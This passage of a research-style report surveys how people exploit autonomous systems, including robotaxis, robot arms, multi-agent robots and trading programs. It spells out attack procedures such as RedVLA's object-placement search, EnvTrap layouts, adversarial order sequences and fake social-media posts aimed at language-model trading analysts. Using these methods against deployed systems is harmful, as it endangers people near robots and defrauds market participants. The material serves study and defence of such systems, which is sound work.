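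Stopping may have been the right decision, since a careful human driver would also stop if someone put a cone on the hood. But a human driver could get out and remove the cone within seconds, while a robotaxi without a driver has to wait for a passenger, a passer-by or company staff to do it. The protesters exploited this slow recovery as well as the car's caution.

People can have the same effect by standing in front of a car. In 2024, a passenger in San Francisco filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and asked for her phone number. The car did not move until they left. A human driver should not have driven into them either, but might have reversed or found a way around. Blocking a car like this can be an offence, and it is more serious when someone is trapped inside.

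The attack reported in 2025 exploited ride ordering rather than the cars' driving. About 50 people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at about the same time, without intending to ride in them. The cars drove there and waited for passengers, as they were supposed to. According to the organizer, Waymo then stopped offering rides in the surrounding blocks until the next morning. Ordering a taxi and not taking it is not normally a crime, but organizing people to do so on this scale could break the company's terms or lead to liability for blocking a street.

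This attack exploited the booking system, which apparently treated each order as a normal request. Human taxi drivers would probably have responded to the orders too, at least at first. The company might have prevented the attack by limiting how many cars it sends to one street, but not with a better driving policy.

Learned errors are harder to identify on the street because outsiders rarely know what the software computed. Song and colleagues cite a video in which another car passes a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and the Tesla steers off the road, forcing its driver to take over. They describe the other driver as aggressive or inconsiderate but not clearly malicious. The incident resembles their simulated attacks, but the video alone can't show whether perception, prediction or planning failed.

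### Why a yielding car can be exploited

Most of these incidents depend on a car giving way to avoid hurting someone. A collision is bad for both sides, so driving is not zero-sum, and others can therefore exploit even the best policy.

In an invented example, a person at the roadside can wait for a car to pass or step out in front of it. The car can either brake whenever someone steps out or never brake. Either side loses 1 point for a short delay. In a collision, the car loses 1,000 points and the person loses 10,000.

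| | Person waits | Person steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes when necessary | Car 0, person −1 | Car −1, person 0 |
| Car never brakes | Car 0, person −1 | Car −1,000, person −10,000 |

If the car brakes when necessary, the person does best by stepping out every time, and the car loses a point at each encounter. No other policy in the table guarantees the car a better result, since a car that never brakes could lose 1,000 points. The braking policy therefore has an exploitability of zero, even though anyone can take advantage of it.

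The person may be bluffing and ready to jump back if the car doesn't slow down. Even if 99% of people would do so, the average penalty for driving on would be 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points, ten times the penalty for braking. Driving on would be worthwhile only if fewer than one person in 1,000 stayed in the road. With a realistic value on human life, it would be worthwhile only if the person were almost certain to move.

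If people know that a car will always brake, more of them may step in front of it. Each stop may be the right decision, but the delays add up over a day. Volvo's plan for unmarked cars addressed this problem without making the cars less careful, because drivers can't deliberately exploit a self-driving car they don't recognize as one.

A car that yields can still have defects if it loses more time than a competent driver would. At a busy stop sign, for example, a driver might edge forward to show that they intend to go, while a car that never does this may wait much longer.

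The parked bicycles at Apollo's stop sign are therefore a different problem from a person standing in the road. Waiting for the bicycles made no one safer, so Apollo's developers could remove the flaw without making the car more dangerous to anyone. But the people who blocked the Waymo in San Francisco would have been in danger if it had driven on.

### Simpler ways to stop or damage a car

Someone who wants to stop a single robotaxi has little reason to search for a planning flaw, because they can stand in front of it, put a large object in its lane, puncture a tyre or cover a sensor. These methods work even if the car has a good planner, and some also work against human drivers. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about a stop sign, where knocking it over is easier than changing its appearance.

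Objects beside the road have some advantages for an attacker. They look like ordinary rubbish, human drivers can pass them, and the attacker doesn't have to stay. The same arrangement could stop every passing car that has the same flaw. Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might do this to damage a competitor's reputation, or that someone might block the road outside a fire station, but they don't claim that either has happened.

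An attacker who wants to cause a crash would gain mainly deniability from the manoeuvres that Song and colleagues found. Ramming the car would be more reliable, but it would endanger the attacker and make the blame obvious. The deniability may not last, because self-driving cars often record their surroundings on camera, and investigators could compare several incidents involving the same driver.

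Song and colleagues call their manoeuvres "low liability" because the attacking car obeys a chosen set of traffic rules. A driver who deliberately causes a crash can still be guilty of a serious offence, even without speeding or crossing a line, although a prosecutor would have to prove intent.

The mass booking is the best example of an attack whose effect simple sabotage could not easily match. It affected many cars at once, and the participants needed only an app. Waymo also had to withdraw service from the area, so the disruption went beyond the time its cars spent waiting. Organizing 50 people takes some effort, but far less than finding and practising a manoeuvre that makes a particular driving system crash.

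## Robots that work among people

Robots in warehouses, hospitals and shops also share their space with people who could get in their way. There is less evidence about attacks on these robots than about attacks on cars, and most of it comes from simulation. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers relevant to the safety of AI systems that sense and act in the physical world. Its table of attacks on robot control has eleven entries labelled "adversarial policy", and only one of these, RedVLA, lists a real robot as its test environment.

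The label is also much broader than the attack that Gleave and colleagues described. Sorted by what the attacker changes, the eleven entries look like this:

| What the attacker changes | Entries in the survey |
|---|---|
| Another agent's behaviour | AP-MARL, IMAP, SUB-PLAY |
| The state data the robot receives | SA-RL, PA-AD, RAT |
| The camera image or viewing conditions | ANNIE-Attack, LIBERO-Plus |
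| The wording of the instruction | ERT, DAERT |
| The objects in the scene | RedVLA |

AP-MARL appears to be the survey's name for Gleave and colleagues' attack. SA-RL, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, edits the agent's inputs. Only the three entries in the first row use an embodied opponent, and all three were simulated. The one entry with a real robot has no opponent.

The survey sorts research on people and robots under two headings, object handover and misplaced trust. Neither covers a person who deliberately blocks or outmanoeuvres a robot.

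### Adding one object to the scene

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into a robot's movements. Their attacker adds one object, such as a knife, to a scene that the robot normally handles well. The search for a harmful position works as follows:

1. The attacker records the path of the robot's gripper during the ordinary task.
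2. A program marks the places where the gripper travels, closes on something or moves back and forth, and puts the new object in one of them.
3. The robot tries the task again. If nothing unsafe happens, the program moves the object 1 cm toward the point where the gripper came closest. If the aim is to make the robot pick the object up, it uses the nearest point where the gripper closed.
4. The program repeats the third step up to ten times.

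The object moves at most 10 cm from its starting position. The attacker has to watch the robot work but doesn't need the network's weights.

In simulations with six models, the attack caused the intended unsafe event in 64.9% of runs with OpenVLA, the least affected model, and 95.5% with π0.5, the most affected. More capable models were generally easier to attack. An improved version of OpenVLA completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 76.5%, but the attack succeeded in 90.5% of its runs. One likely reason is that a robot must complete part of its task before it reaches the hazard, and a less capable robot may fail earlier.

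These rates count unsafe events, and the robot may still finish its job. π0.5 completed 62.1% of its tasks in the altered scenes.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a small test on two real Franka robot arms. The arms had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, which they did more than 90% of the time in ordinary scenes. When the researchers laid a knife on the target object and stood cups along the arm's path, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of runs, with ten runs per task.

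Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If nine end badly, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 56% to nearly 100%. The researchers also seem to have placed the objects by hand, so the test shows that such scenes are dangerous for real robot arms, but not that the automatic search works on hardware.

A competent agent would avoid these failures. For example, a person asked to move a pear with a knife lying on it would move the knife first.

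### Rearranging what is already there

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker even less freedom. The attacker may look at the scene and move objects by up to half a metre before the robot starts, but may not add anything, change the instruction, touch the sensors or read the network. A cleaner, visitor or colleague in a shared workplace could move objects in this way.

One example is a robot told to clear a desk. In the safe layout, it can remove a book without causing harm. In the trap layout, a heavy object rests on the book and falls when the robot pulls the book away. In the control layout, the heavy object stands beside the book, which changes the scene as much as the trap does but removes the hazard.

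In simulation, five robot policies caused a hazard in 78.6% to 92.9% of trap scenes and in at most 1.4% of control scenes. The control scenes were also unfamiliar to the robots, so unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain the hazards. This comparison separates the effect of the trap from the effect of an unfamiliar scene, which RedVLA does not do.

The robots mostly failed to react to the change in layout. In more than 90% of the paired scenes, a policy's first eight actions were identical in the safe and trap layouts. This is the opposite of the error made by the humanoid runner, which reacted to a posture it should have ignored.

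People noticed the hazards easily. Ten volunteers looked at photographs of 30 scenes, along with the robot's instruction, and judged whether the action was safe. Their accuracy was 95.7%, averaged over trap and safe scenes. The comparison with the robots is a little unfair, because the volunteers knew they were looking for hazards, while the robots had only been told to do a task.

EnvTrap has seven kinds of trap, and some fit the threat model better than others. Moving an object into the path of a microwave door clearly creates a hazard. It is less clear how rearranging objects would make a robot grip a bottle too loosely or carry a cup too fast. Putting plastic into a hot pan is dangerous wherever the other objects are.

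Liu and colleagues also tested three of the policies on physical robots. They ran 20 trials per policy for each kind of trap, or 420 trap trials in total, which is a large number for hardware. The robots caused a hazard in 82.4% of trap trials and 1.2% of control trials.

| Policy | Safe tasks completed, simulation | Safe tasks completed, hardware | Hazards in trap scenes, simulation | Hazards in trap scenes, hardware |
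|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 57.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| π0 | 95.7% | 64.3% | 92.9% | 80.7% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 55.7% | 78.6% | 87.1% |

The robots completed far fewer safe tasks on hardware than in simulation, only 59.0% overall, but they set off the traps about as often. If a trap went off only when the robot would have finished its task, the hazard rate should have been close to 59%. Many of the accidents must therefore have happened during attempts that would have failed anyway. For example, a robot can bring down an object on top of a book even if it fails to put the book away.

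The physical tests used only one task for each kind of trap. The researchers chose tasks they could safely reset and repeat, which probably excluded the most dangerous ones.

EnvTrap and RedVLA each also include a guard that monitors the robot to stop it before an accident. The EnvTrap guard is a separate vision-language model, trained on trap scenes, that predicts the outcome of each proposed action. It reduced the hazard rate on the physical robots from 82.4% to 19.5% and hardly changed how many safe tasks they completed. It worked worst when an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, and 35% to 50% of those trials still ended in a collision. RedVLA's guard monitors the robot network's internal activations. It lowered the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 46.7% on tasks missing from its training data, but the robot's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 10 percentage points.

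### Patterned objects and the loss from simulation to reality

A placed object can also mislead a robot by its appearance. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, designed surface patterns that make a robot arm reach for the wrong object. The arm's camera is mounted on its wrist, so the view changes as the arm moves. A flat printed pattern looks squashed from the side, so the researchers covered a whole three-dimensional object.

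Their program simulated the arm's approach from many positions and computed how to change the pattern so that the arm's next movement would point more directly at the patterned object. It started with distant views, where only large patches of colour are visible, then added fine detail for close views. This took about five hours on one graphics card and required white-box access to the arm's policy.

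The researchers then made the objects and tested them with a Fetch robot in two settings with different target objects. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot reached for the patterned object instead of its target. Each percentage for the physical robot is based on 30 trials.

| Setting and patterned object | Simulation | Hardware | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
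| Soup can as target, patterned cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 11.6 |
| Soup can as target, patterned cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 2.9 |
| Cube as target, patterned cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 22.8 |
| Cube as target, patterned cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 22.1 |

Lee and colleagues call the loss slight and attribute it to lighting, shadows and print quality. "Slight" fits the first setting better than the second, where the attack's success rate fell by almost a third. Under changing light from a monitor, the rate fell further, to 36.7% in the first setting and 33.3% in the second.

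The EnvTrap layouts worked almost as well on hardware as in simulation, probably because they depend on gravity and the positions of objects, which a simulator reproduces fairly well. The patterns depend on how one network responds to exact colours and shapes. The humanoid blocker's attack seems closer to the patterns, since only particular movements disrupted the runner. A real runner would have to estimate the blocker's posture from noisy sensors, and the noise could make the attack fail, though nobody seems to have tested this.

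### A traitor in a team of small robots

The physical-robot experiment most similar to Gleave and colleagues' attack appears in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Ten small wheeled robots start at random places in an indoor arena and must gather in one spot. The attacker controls one robot and tries to keep the group apart.

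The attacker trained in simulation against frozen victims. It received a reward for the distance between the robots and a second reward for its influence on the others:

1. One network learned to predict each victim's next action from the state and everyone's current actions.
2. Another network learned by trial and error to name a target action for each victim, chosen to do the most damage to the team.
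3. The attacker earned more when the predicted actions came closer to those targets.

The attacker could use the complete state during training, but only its own observations afterwards. The researchers then froze its policy and tested it on a real robot, running each attack they compared ten times.

Their attack scored significantly better than four older ones, including Gleave and colleagues'. In the photographed runs, the older attackers drove away while the other nine robots gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one robot was drawn away from the group and joined the attacker.

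The score counts the distance between all the robots, including the traitor, so the traitor can raise it by driving into a corner without affecting the others. The lured robot is better evidence that the attack affects other robots, although following the traitor may have been reasonable. The lured robot's task was to gather with its teammates, and it could not detect that one of them had changed sides. As in other cooperative tasks, even the best possible policy might be vulnerable to this attack.

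Li and colleagues describe this as the first real-world test of an adversarial policy. A trained adversary has therefore misled at least one physical robot, in a laboratory, by acting through a hijacked teammate of robots that the same researchers had trained. A search found no published case in which a trained rival beat a physical robot in a contest, or in which any trained adversary defeated a robot that someone else had put into service. Such a case may still exist, because the search was limited to one query about robot swarms in a preprint archive.

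### People who obstruct or outplay robots

People can find a robot's weaknesses without a training algorithm. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that moved around a Japanese shopping centre. The robot stopped for people to avoid collisions, so any child could hold it up by standing in front of it. Children did this repeatedly, and some kicked or punched the robot.

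Stopping was the right response, as it is for a robotaxi with a pedestrian in front of it, so the developers kept it and changed what the robot did beforehand. They built a statistical model of when children were likely to turn abusive, and the robot used it to leave before the abuse started. This reduced the abuse in the real shopping centre. The children were also able to adapt, and could in principle have learned to cut off the robot's escape.

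Sport is a better test of skill, because a match is zero-sum. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) reports 29 matches between people and a Google DeepMind robot arm, of which the robot won 13. It beat every beginner and won 55% of its matches against intermediate players, but lost to all the most advanced players.

Skilled players noticed within a single match that the robot was poor at returning underspin, and the researchers' measurements confirmed it. But the players already knew a lot about table tennis, and underspin is an obvious thing to try against a new opponent.

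During a match, the robot tracked how its opponent played and how well its own strokes were working, and used this to choose among its existing strokes, but it could not learn new ones. The developers could adapt it further between sessions, when they trained it in simulation on shots collected from human play.

A strong player would use underspin against a human amateur too, so these defeats mainly show that the robot was the weaker player. To show a weakness like the humanoid runner's, researchers would need to find a stroke that beats the robot but that equally skilled humans return easily.

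### What changes on hardware

The main obstacle for a trained attacker is getting enough practice. If a real robot made 20 decisions per second, the 20 million time steps that Gleave and colleagues' attackers trained for would take more than eleven days of continuous play. A humanoid victim that fell over every few seconds would probably break long before then, and its owner would notice the falls. Joint wear would also change how the victim moved, so the attacker would face a slightly different target each day.

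An attacker can avoid this by training in simulation, as the swarm attacker did, but then needs a good model of the robot's policy and body. For a commercial robot with secret software, the attacker may have neither. The traps in EnvTrap require no practice against the victim, because they come from a list of physical hazards.

Researchers also find it hard to repeat a physical action exactly. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) describes a learned attack on a four-legged robot's walking policy, which was developed for a team that won DARPA's underground robotics challenge. In simulation, the attacker could push the robot and alter its commands and sensor readings. The researchers left the pushes out of the real-world comparison because they could not reproduce them accurately. The real robot still fell when the attack combined misleading commands with errors of no more than 3 degrees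 in its sensed orientation.

A shove or a feint comes out slightly differently each time, which may partly explain why hardware studies contain so few embodied opponents. Researchers can send the same false sensor reading in every trial, and a knife stays where they put it. Even the human in Blockland, whose loitering stopped Lim and Soh's robot, was simulated and could stand at the same coordinates in every run.

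Running only a few trials is a bigger problem when testing defences than when testing attacks, because one clear accident is enough to show that a robot has a weakness. A robot that passes 30 trials without an accident could still fail about 10% of the time, and an attacker who found the right conditions could make it fail much more often.

Emergency stops and supervisors affect some attacks more than others. A robot that halts whenever someone comes too close is less likely to hurt anyone, but easier to delay. A supervisor can free a blocked robot within seconds, so the delay may not matter much in a staffed warehouse. Both safeguards may act too late when a robot pulls a book from under a heavy object, because the action looks normal until the object starts to fall.

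## Trading programs and the traders who learned their habits

A trading program on a stock exchange trades with anyone who meets its price, so someone can learn how it reacts by repeatedly buying a few shares and watching what it does next. Two Norwegian day traders did this in 2007 and 2008 with a program that the brokerage firm Timber Hill ran on the Oslo stock exchange, and they made money from it for several months.

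The two men had only black-box access, and the program received accurate information about their trades, so the case is one of the clearest examples of embodied opponents beating a program in commercial use. However, the program is not known to have been a learned policy. The court that described it in most detail attributed its behaviour to its programming and did not mention training.

### How the two traders moved the price

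Timber Hill, a unit of the American company Interactive Brokers, acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell the same share throughout the day. It set its selling price (the ask) slightly above its buying price (the bid) and hoped to earn the difference, called the spread.

According to Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), the program withdrew its remaining offer and raised both of these prices when someone bought shares from it, and lowered both when someone sold to it. It did this after every trade, however small.

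The traders exploited this rule in three phases:

1. They bought a fairly large block of shares at the program's ask. The trade confirmation told them that the seller was Timber Hill.
2. They bought a few more shares at a time, each time at the new, higher ask. They continued until the bid was high enough for them to sell everything at a profit.
3. They sold the shares back to the program, usually filling its whole buy order each time. The program lowered its prices after each sale, so the last shares sold for less than the first.

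They also used the reverse pattern, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the shares back more cheaply.

The three shares were Hafslund series B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell series B. Few other people traded them, so few orders interfered with the pattern. The traders still had to work fast, often finishing within a few minutes, before anyone else could disrupt the prices.

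The men, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, did not know each other and discovered the weakness independently. In a newspaper interview quoted by Information Age, Larsen called the system "fairly obvious" and said he could see how it behaved after trading against it a few times. A rule that moves the price in the same direction after every purchase is much easier to discover than the humanoid runner's weakness.

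The figures below come from the judgment, except for the press estimates. The judgment omits the men's names, but the gains identify each man.

| | Veiby | Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Period in the indictment | 21 November 2007 to 31 March 2008 | 9 January to 14 March 2008 |
| Counts of manipulation | 42 | 30 |
| Gain before brokerage fees | 243,000 kroner | 156,442 kroner |
| Gain reported in the press | 250,000 kroner | 160,000 kroner |

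Financial Planning's *Norwegian Day Traders Arrested for Cracking Brokerage Algorithm* dated the start of the trading to March 2007. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* dated it to November 2007, which matches the indictment, so March is probably a mistake. Both articles reported more than 2,200 orders or transactions.

The average gain was about 5,500 kroner per count. If all 2,200 orders belonged to the 72 counts, the men made about 180 kroner per order before fees.

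### Why the price rule could be exploited

In a simple invented example, a trader holds 1,000 shares bought at 100 each, and a market-making program offers to buy or sell at 100. The program's flaw is that it raises its price by 0.5 after every purchase, whatever the size.

The trader makes ten purchases of 10 shares each, at 100, 100.5 and so on up to 104.5. These 100 shares cost 10,225, which brings the total cost to 110,225. The program's price is now 105. If the program buys all 1,100 shares at that price, the trader receives 115,500 and gains 5,275.

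This version overstates the trader's profit, because Timber Hill's program had a spread and lowered its prices as the trader sold the shares back. The next table adds these features. In the rows with a spread, the program buys at 1 below its selling price. In the rows with several sales, the trader sells eleven lots of 100 shares, and the price falls by 0.5 after each lot.

| Spread | How the trader sells | Gain |
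|---|---|---|
| None | All at once | 5,275 |
| 1 | All at once | 4,175 |
| None | Eleven lots | 2,525 |
| 1 | Eleven lots | 1,425 |

The scheme still makes money in the last row, but brokerage fees could easily remove the gain. The trader places 22 orders, including the original purchase, so a fee of 65 per order would turn the gain into a small loss.

The flaw is that the price depends on the number of trades, regardless of how many shares change hands. A trader can raise the value of a whole block of shares with ten tiny purchases, then capture most of the increase by selling the block in a few large trades before the price falls back.

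The scheme fails if the price moves in proportion to the number of shares traded. Suppose each share bought raises the price by 0.005 and each share sold lowers it by the same amount. Buying 1,100 shares moves the price from 100 to 105.5, at an average price of 102.75. Selling them moves the price back to 100, at the same average price. However the orders are divided, the trader breaks even on the price moves and loses the spread and the fees.

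Timber Hill's program also raised its price on very little evidence. If a buyer takes every share on offer at the best price, there may be demand for more, so a higher price makes sense. A buyer who takes only a few of them has shown much less interest, but the program treated both cases the same way.

Two of the Supreme Court judges pointed out that a competent human market maker would probably have noticed the losses and stopped, but the program could not correct itself until the people responsible for it discovered the problem. Like the humanoid runner, the program did not adapt to the attack, so the traders could use the same method for months.

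The majority of the judges observed, however, that a firm might reasonably keep such a rule and accept some losses to traders who anticipate its program if preventing those losses would cost more. Whether this applied to Timber Hill depends on how much its rule earned from other traders, which the judgment doesn't report.

### Two convictions and an acquittal

On 12 October 2010, the Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days in prison and Larsen one of 90 days. It also ordered Veiby to forfeit 165,000 kroner and Larsen 105,000, about two-thirds of their gross gains.

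*Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a set of slides by a member of the exchange's investigation team, quotes the court's reasons. The men had designed their trades to mislead a machine, and were charged with misleading the market through it. The court worried that such trading would spread if it were legal, and that the resulting price swings would discourage investors.

An appeals court acquitted the men on 18 October 2011. The prosecution appealed to Norway's Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal by three votes to two on 2 May 2012. AmCham Norway's online copy of the Financial Times report, *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, is dated 5 February 2012, apparently because someone swapped the day and the month.

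All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the statutory definition of market manipulation. The small purchases falsely signalled demand for the shares and produced an artificial price. It made no difference that the trades were real or that the men sometimes lost money on them.

The majority nevertheless acquitted them under a general principle of Norwegian criminal law. A court may decline to punish conduct that falls within the wording of a statute if lawmakers did not mean to make it a crime. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, gave several reasons:

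- Expert witnesses and other people in the market regarded the method as accepted practice.
- The men traded openly and gave no false information.
- They were small traders and had done little harm to the market. They mostly bought less than the available volume, so other traders had little reason to think the share was underpriced.
- Timber Hill stopped changing its prices after every trade, which made the market more efficient.
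- Criminal penalties could make it risky for investors to adapt to the predictable behaviour of a trading program.

She reached this conclusion with some doubt, since the men had clearly intended to move the price and had no other legitimate purpose.

Judge Tønder, who wrote the dissent, thought this lack of a legitimate purpose should decide the case. The men could have reported the weakness to the financial regulator, but they used it repeatedly until the exchange caught them. He also questioned whether Timber Hill was the only party affected. A manager at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had affected the prices of the bank's derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the share.

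The decision therefore doesn't establish that anyone may manipulate a price when the other party is a program. Knudsen (2012), the prosecutor who argued the case, raised this question a month after the judgment in his slides, *Robotsaken*. He pointed to the majority's doubts, the assessment of individual facts and a new EU regulation on market abuse.

### Orders placed in order to be cancelled

Spoofing can mislead the same kind of program, but the trader doesn't intend to complete the misleading trades. Suppose a trader wants to sell shares for slightly more than the current price. They place large buy orders just below the current price, so demand looks high. If other traders or programs respond by raising their bids, the spoofer sells to them and cancels the buy orders.

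The exchange's computers accept these orders because they look like any others. Placing them is therefore a permitted action, although the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in the United States. In *United States of America v. Cedric Chanu and James Vorley* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the fraud convictions of two traders who had placed spoofing orders by hand in precious-metals markets.

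Larsen and Veiby, by contrast, completed their trades and took the risk that the price would move against them. A spoofer takes some risk too, because another trader may accept an order before the spoofer cancels it. But a spoofer who cancels in time has shown large demand without buying anything.

### Attacks on learned price models

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an attacker could automatically find orders that mislead machine-learning models that predict share prices. Trading systems use these predictions to help decide whether to buy or sell.

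The models used the order book, the exchange's public list of unfilled orders. For each moment, the researchers averaged the ten best buying prices and ten best selling prices, weighting each by the number of shares wanted or offered at that price. This average can change even if nobody trades. For example, if buyers want 100 shares at 10.00 and sellers offer 100 at 10.02, the average is 10.01. If sellers offer another 100 shares at 10.02, it rises to about 10.013.

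The researchers trained three types of model on Nasdaq data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Each model received 6,000 averages covering one minute and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

The attacker could add orders to the order book but not change other traders' orders. A program simulated how long each added order would stay in the book, then adjusted the orders step by step to make the model's prediction worse. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after the attack. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

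| Share | Linear model | Feed-forward network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 34.7% → 16.7% | 36.6% → 7.2% | 36.4% → 21.8% |
| General Electric | 36.4% → 19.5% | 36.9% → 9.9% | 35.7% → 20.6% |
| Nvidia | 34.2% → 29.0% | 35.7% → 27.6% | 37.1% → 35.6% |

Successful attacks on the Ford and General Electric models required orders worth about $10,000 to $35,000 on average, which made up less than 1% of the shares on the book. Random orders with a budget of more than $2 million reduced accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points, so the failures came from carefully chosen orders rather than extra activity.

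Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded less often. Adding one share changed the average by a relatively large amount, so the attacker could not adjust it finely. Infrequent trading helped Larsen and Veiby because other traders were less likely to interfere, but here it seems to have made the attack harder.

An attacker could not use this first version in a real market because it required the model's weights, the correct prediction for each minute and, in advance, the rest of that minute's market data. For a more realistic version, Goldblum and colleagues computed one fixed sequence of orders that worked on many past minutes, then applied it to new data and to models they had not used to design it.

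A sequence of orders designed on the feed-forward network for Ford fooled the LSTM 40% of the time, counting only cases in which the LSTM would have been right and its correct answer differed from the attacker's target. Since the LSTM was right only 36% of the time, the sequence fooled it on at most about 15% of all its predictions. The LSTM had resisted the first attack better than the other networks, but it was the easiest to fool with orders designed on another model. It probably resisted the first attack because the attacker's search method got stuck, not because it was robust.

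Some of the computed sequences resembled spoofing. In one, orders on alternating sides of the book created a temporary dip in the average, and the model then predicted that the price would recover. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that optimized orders may be harder for regulators to detect than the ones human spoofers design.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone could make money this way. It replayed historical data, so the other traders could not respond to the new orders. The targets were simple models that the researchers had built. These models predicted only slightly better than chance and did not trade. A wrong prediction costs a trading firm money only if the rest of its system acts on it. The attacker's average cost was below $1, excluding transaction fees.

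*Taking Over the Stock Market*, another 2020 study of attacks on price models, instead gives the attacker control of the data stream. A small change to the stream misleads the model without changing the market itself. This is an input perturbation, and comparing the stream with a second copy from the exchange could expose it. The same check would not reveal Goldblum and colleagues' orders, because they would appear in every copy.

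### Attackers that learn to manipulate prices

Larsen and Veiby worked out Timber Hill's rule themselves. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) gives this task to a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent trades in a market model where its orders have a lasting effect on the price that isn't proportional to their size. Although it isn't told how the effect works, it learns profitable round trips, in which it buys and then sells, or the reverse, and ends with no shares.

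The result fits the invented example, in which a disproportionate price rule left something to exploit and a proportional one did not. A trader could also estimate the price rule from market data and calculate the best manipulation, but according to the paper, errors in the estimate can severely reduce the opportunities for profit. A real attacker would learn from trades that cost money, in a market where other people's orders also move the price.

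A learned agent acting as a market maker can also exploit other traders' habits. Investors often split a large order into small ones to hide how much they want to buy. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) studies a learned market maker that trades against such orders. The judges in the Timber Hill case cited such splitting as an example of a misleading signal that lawmakers did not intend to punish.

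An attacker may not need to trade if the target system also takes in news or social-media posts. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests trading systems in which some language models act as analysts and others coordinate their advice. The attacker uses another language model to write plausible social-media posts, which reach the analysts through their ordinary feed. The researchers measure how far the posts change the analysts' and coordinators' views and the system's results on historical data. Some arrangements of the models reduced the effect.

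The feed correctly reports that someone published the post, but the post's claims may be false. In the Timber Hill trades, by contrast, the program received no false statement. A trading system could check a claim against other sources, but it would find nothing false about a trade that really took place.

### Bait for trading bots on Ethereum

A much larger trap for trading programs came in April 2023 on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record of cryptocurrency transactions). New transactions wait in a public queue until a computer called a validator adds them to the record in a block. Programs called sandwich bots search this queue for large purchases. They buy the same token just before the large purchase and sell it just afterwards, when the price has risen.

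Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, used this habit against the bots. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* gives the clearest account of how it worked:

1. The brothers placed eight bait purchases in the queue when their own validator was due to propose the next block. Several bots prepared trades around them.
2. A relay, a service that passes blocks to validators, was keeping the bots' plans hidden. It was supposed to release them only after the validator had committed itself by signature to publishing that block unchanged. The brothers' validator gave a faulty signature, which the relay failed to check properly, and the relay released the plans.
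3. The brothers built a different block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait purchases with large sales by the brothers.

The bots bought at inflated prices and were left with almost worthless tokens, losing about $25 million in total. The validator was penalized about 1 ether, Ethereum's own currency, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026).

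Only the first step was an attack through permitted actions alone. The bait purchases were really in the queue, and the bots responded as the brothers expected. But the brothers also needed a flaw in the relay's software to read and replace the rest of the block, so the case is partly an ordinary software exploit. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the bots were learned policies.

Prosecutors charged the brothers in 2024 with offences including wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025 after the jury could not agree on a verdict, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported. She acquitted both men on 16 November 2026.

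The law firm Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains her reasoning. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim's decision, and prosecutors had not proved one. Placing a bait purchase in a public queue was not a promise to the bots that it would end up in a particular block. Prosecutors also had not shown that a validator's signature was a promise of a valid block.

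Clarke distinguished this from spoofing, in which traders on regulated markets place orders they intend to cancel, breaking those markets' rules. No comparable rules bound the brothers on Ethereum. Someone who trapped a trading program in the same way on a regulated exchange could therefore face a different result. Protos' *Code is Law* points out that her ruling did not decide whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke other laws.

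### Why profitable attacks remain difficult

A trader who exploits a program earns money directly, so they have a stronger reason to look for weaknesses than someone who blocks a robotaxi. They can also use very small orders to learn how the program responds, which may cost little. If the method works, they can repeat it without travelling or risking injury.

Other participants often don't know who is trading. In the Norwegian case, they could see that the orders came through the same broker, but not that one person placed them. The authorities could still identify the traders. Brokers know their customers, and prosecutors also identified the Peraire-Bueno brothers.

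Fees and the victim's limits reduce the profit. Timber Hill's program offered to buy only a certain number of shares at each price, so the traders could sell only that many at the highest price. Larger trades also attracted attention. Larsen told the Financial Times that his problems began when he placed some larger trades because he was bored on holiday in Florida.

The lack of other traders made share prices easier to move, but it also made the manipulation conspicuous. The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms, and its staff examined well over 100 cases. Kjøde reports that in most of these cases, three brokerage firms accounted for 80% to 90% of the trading volume.
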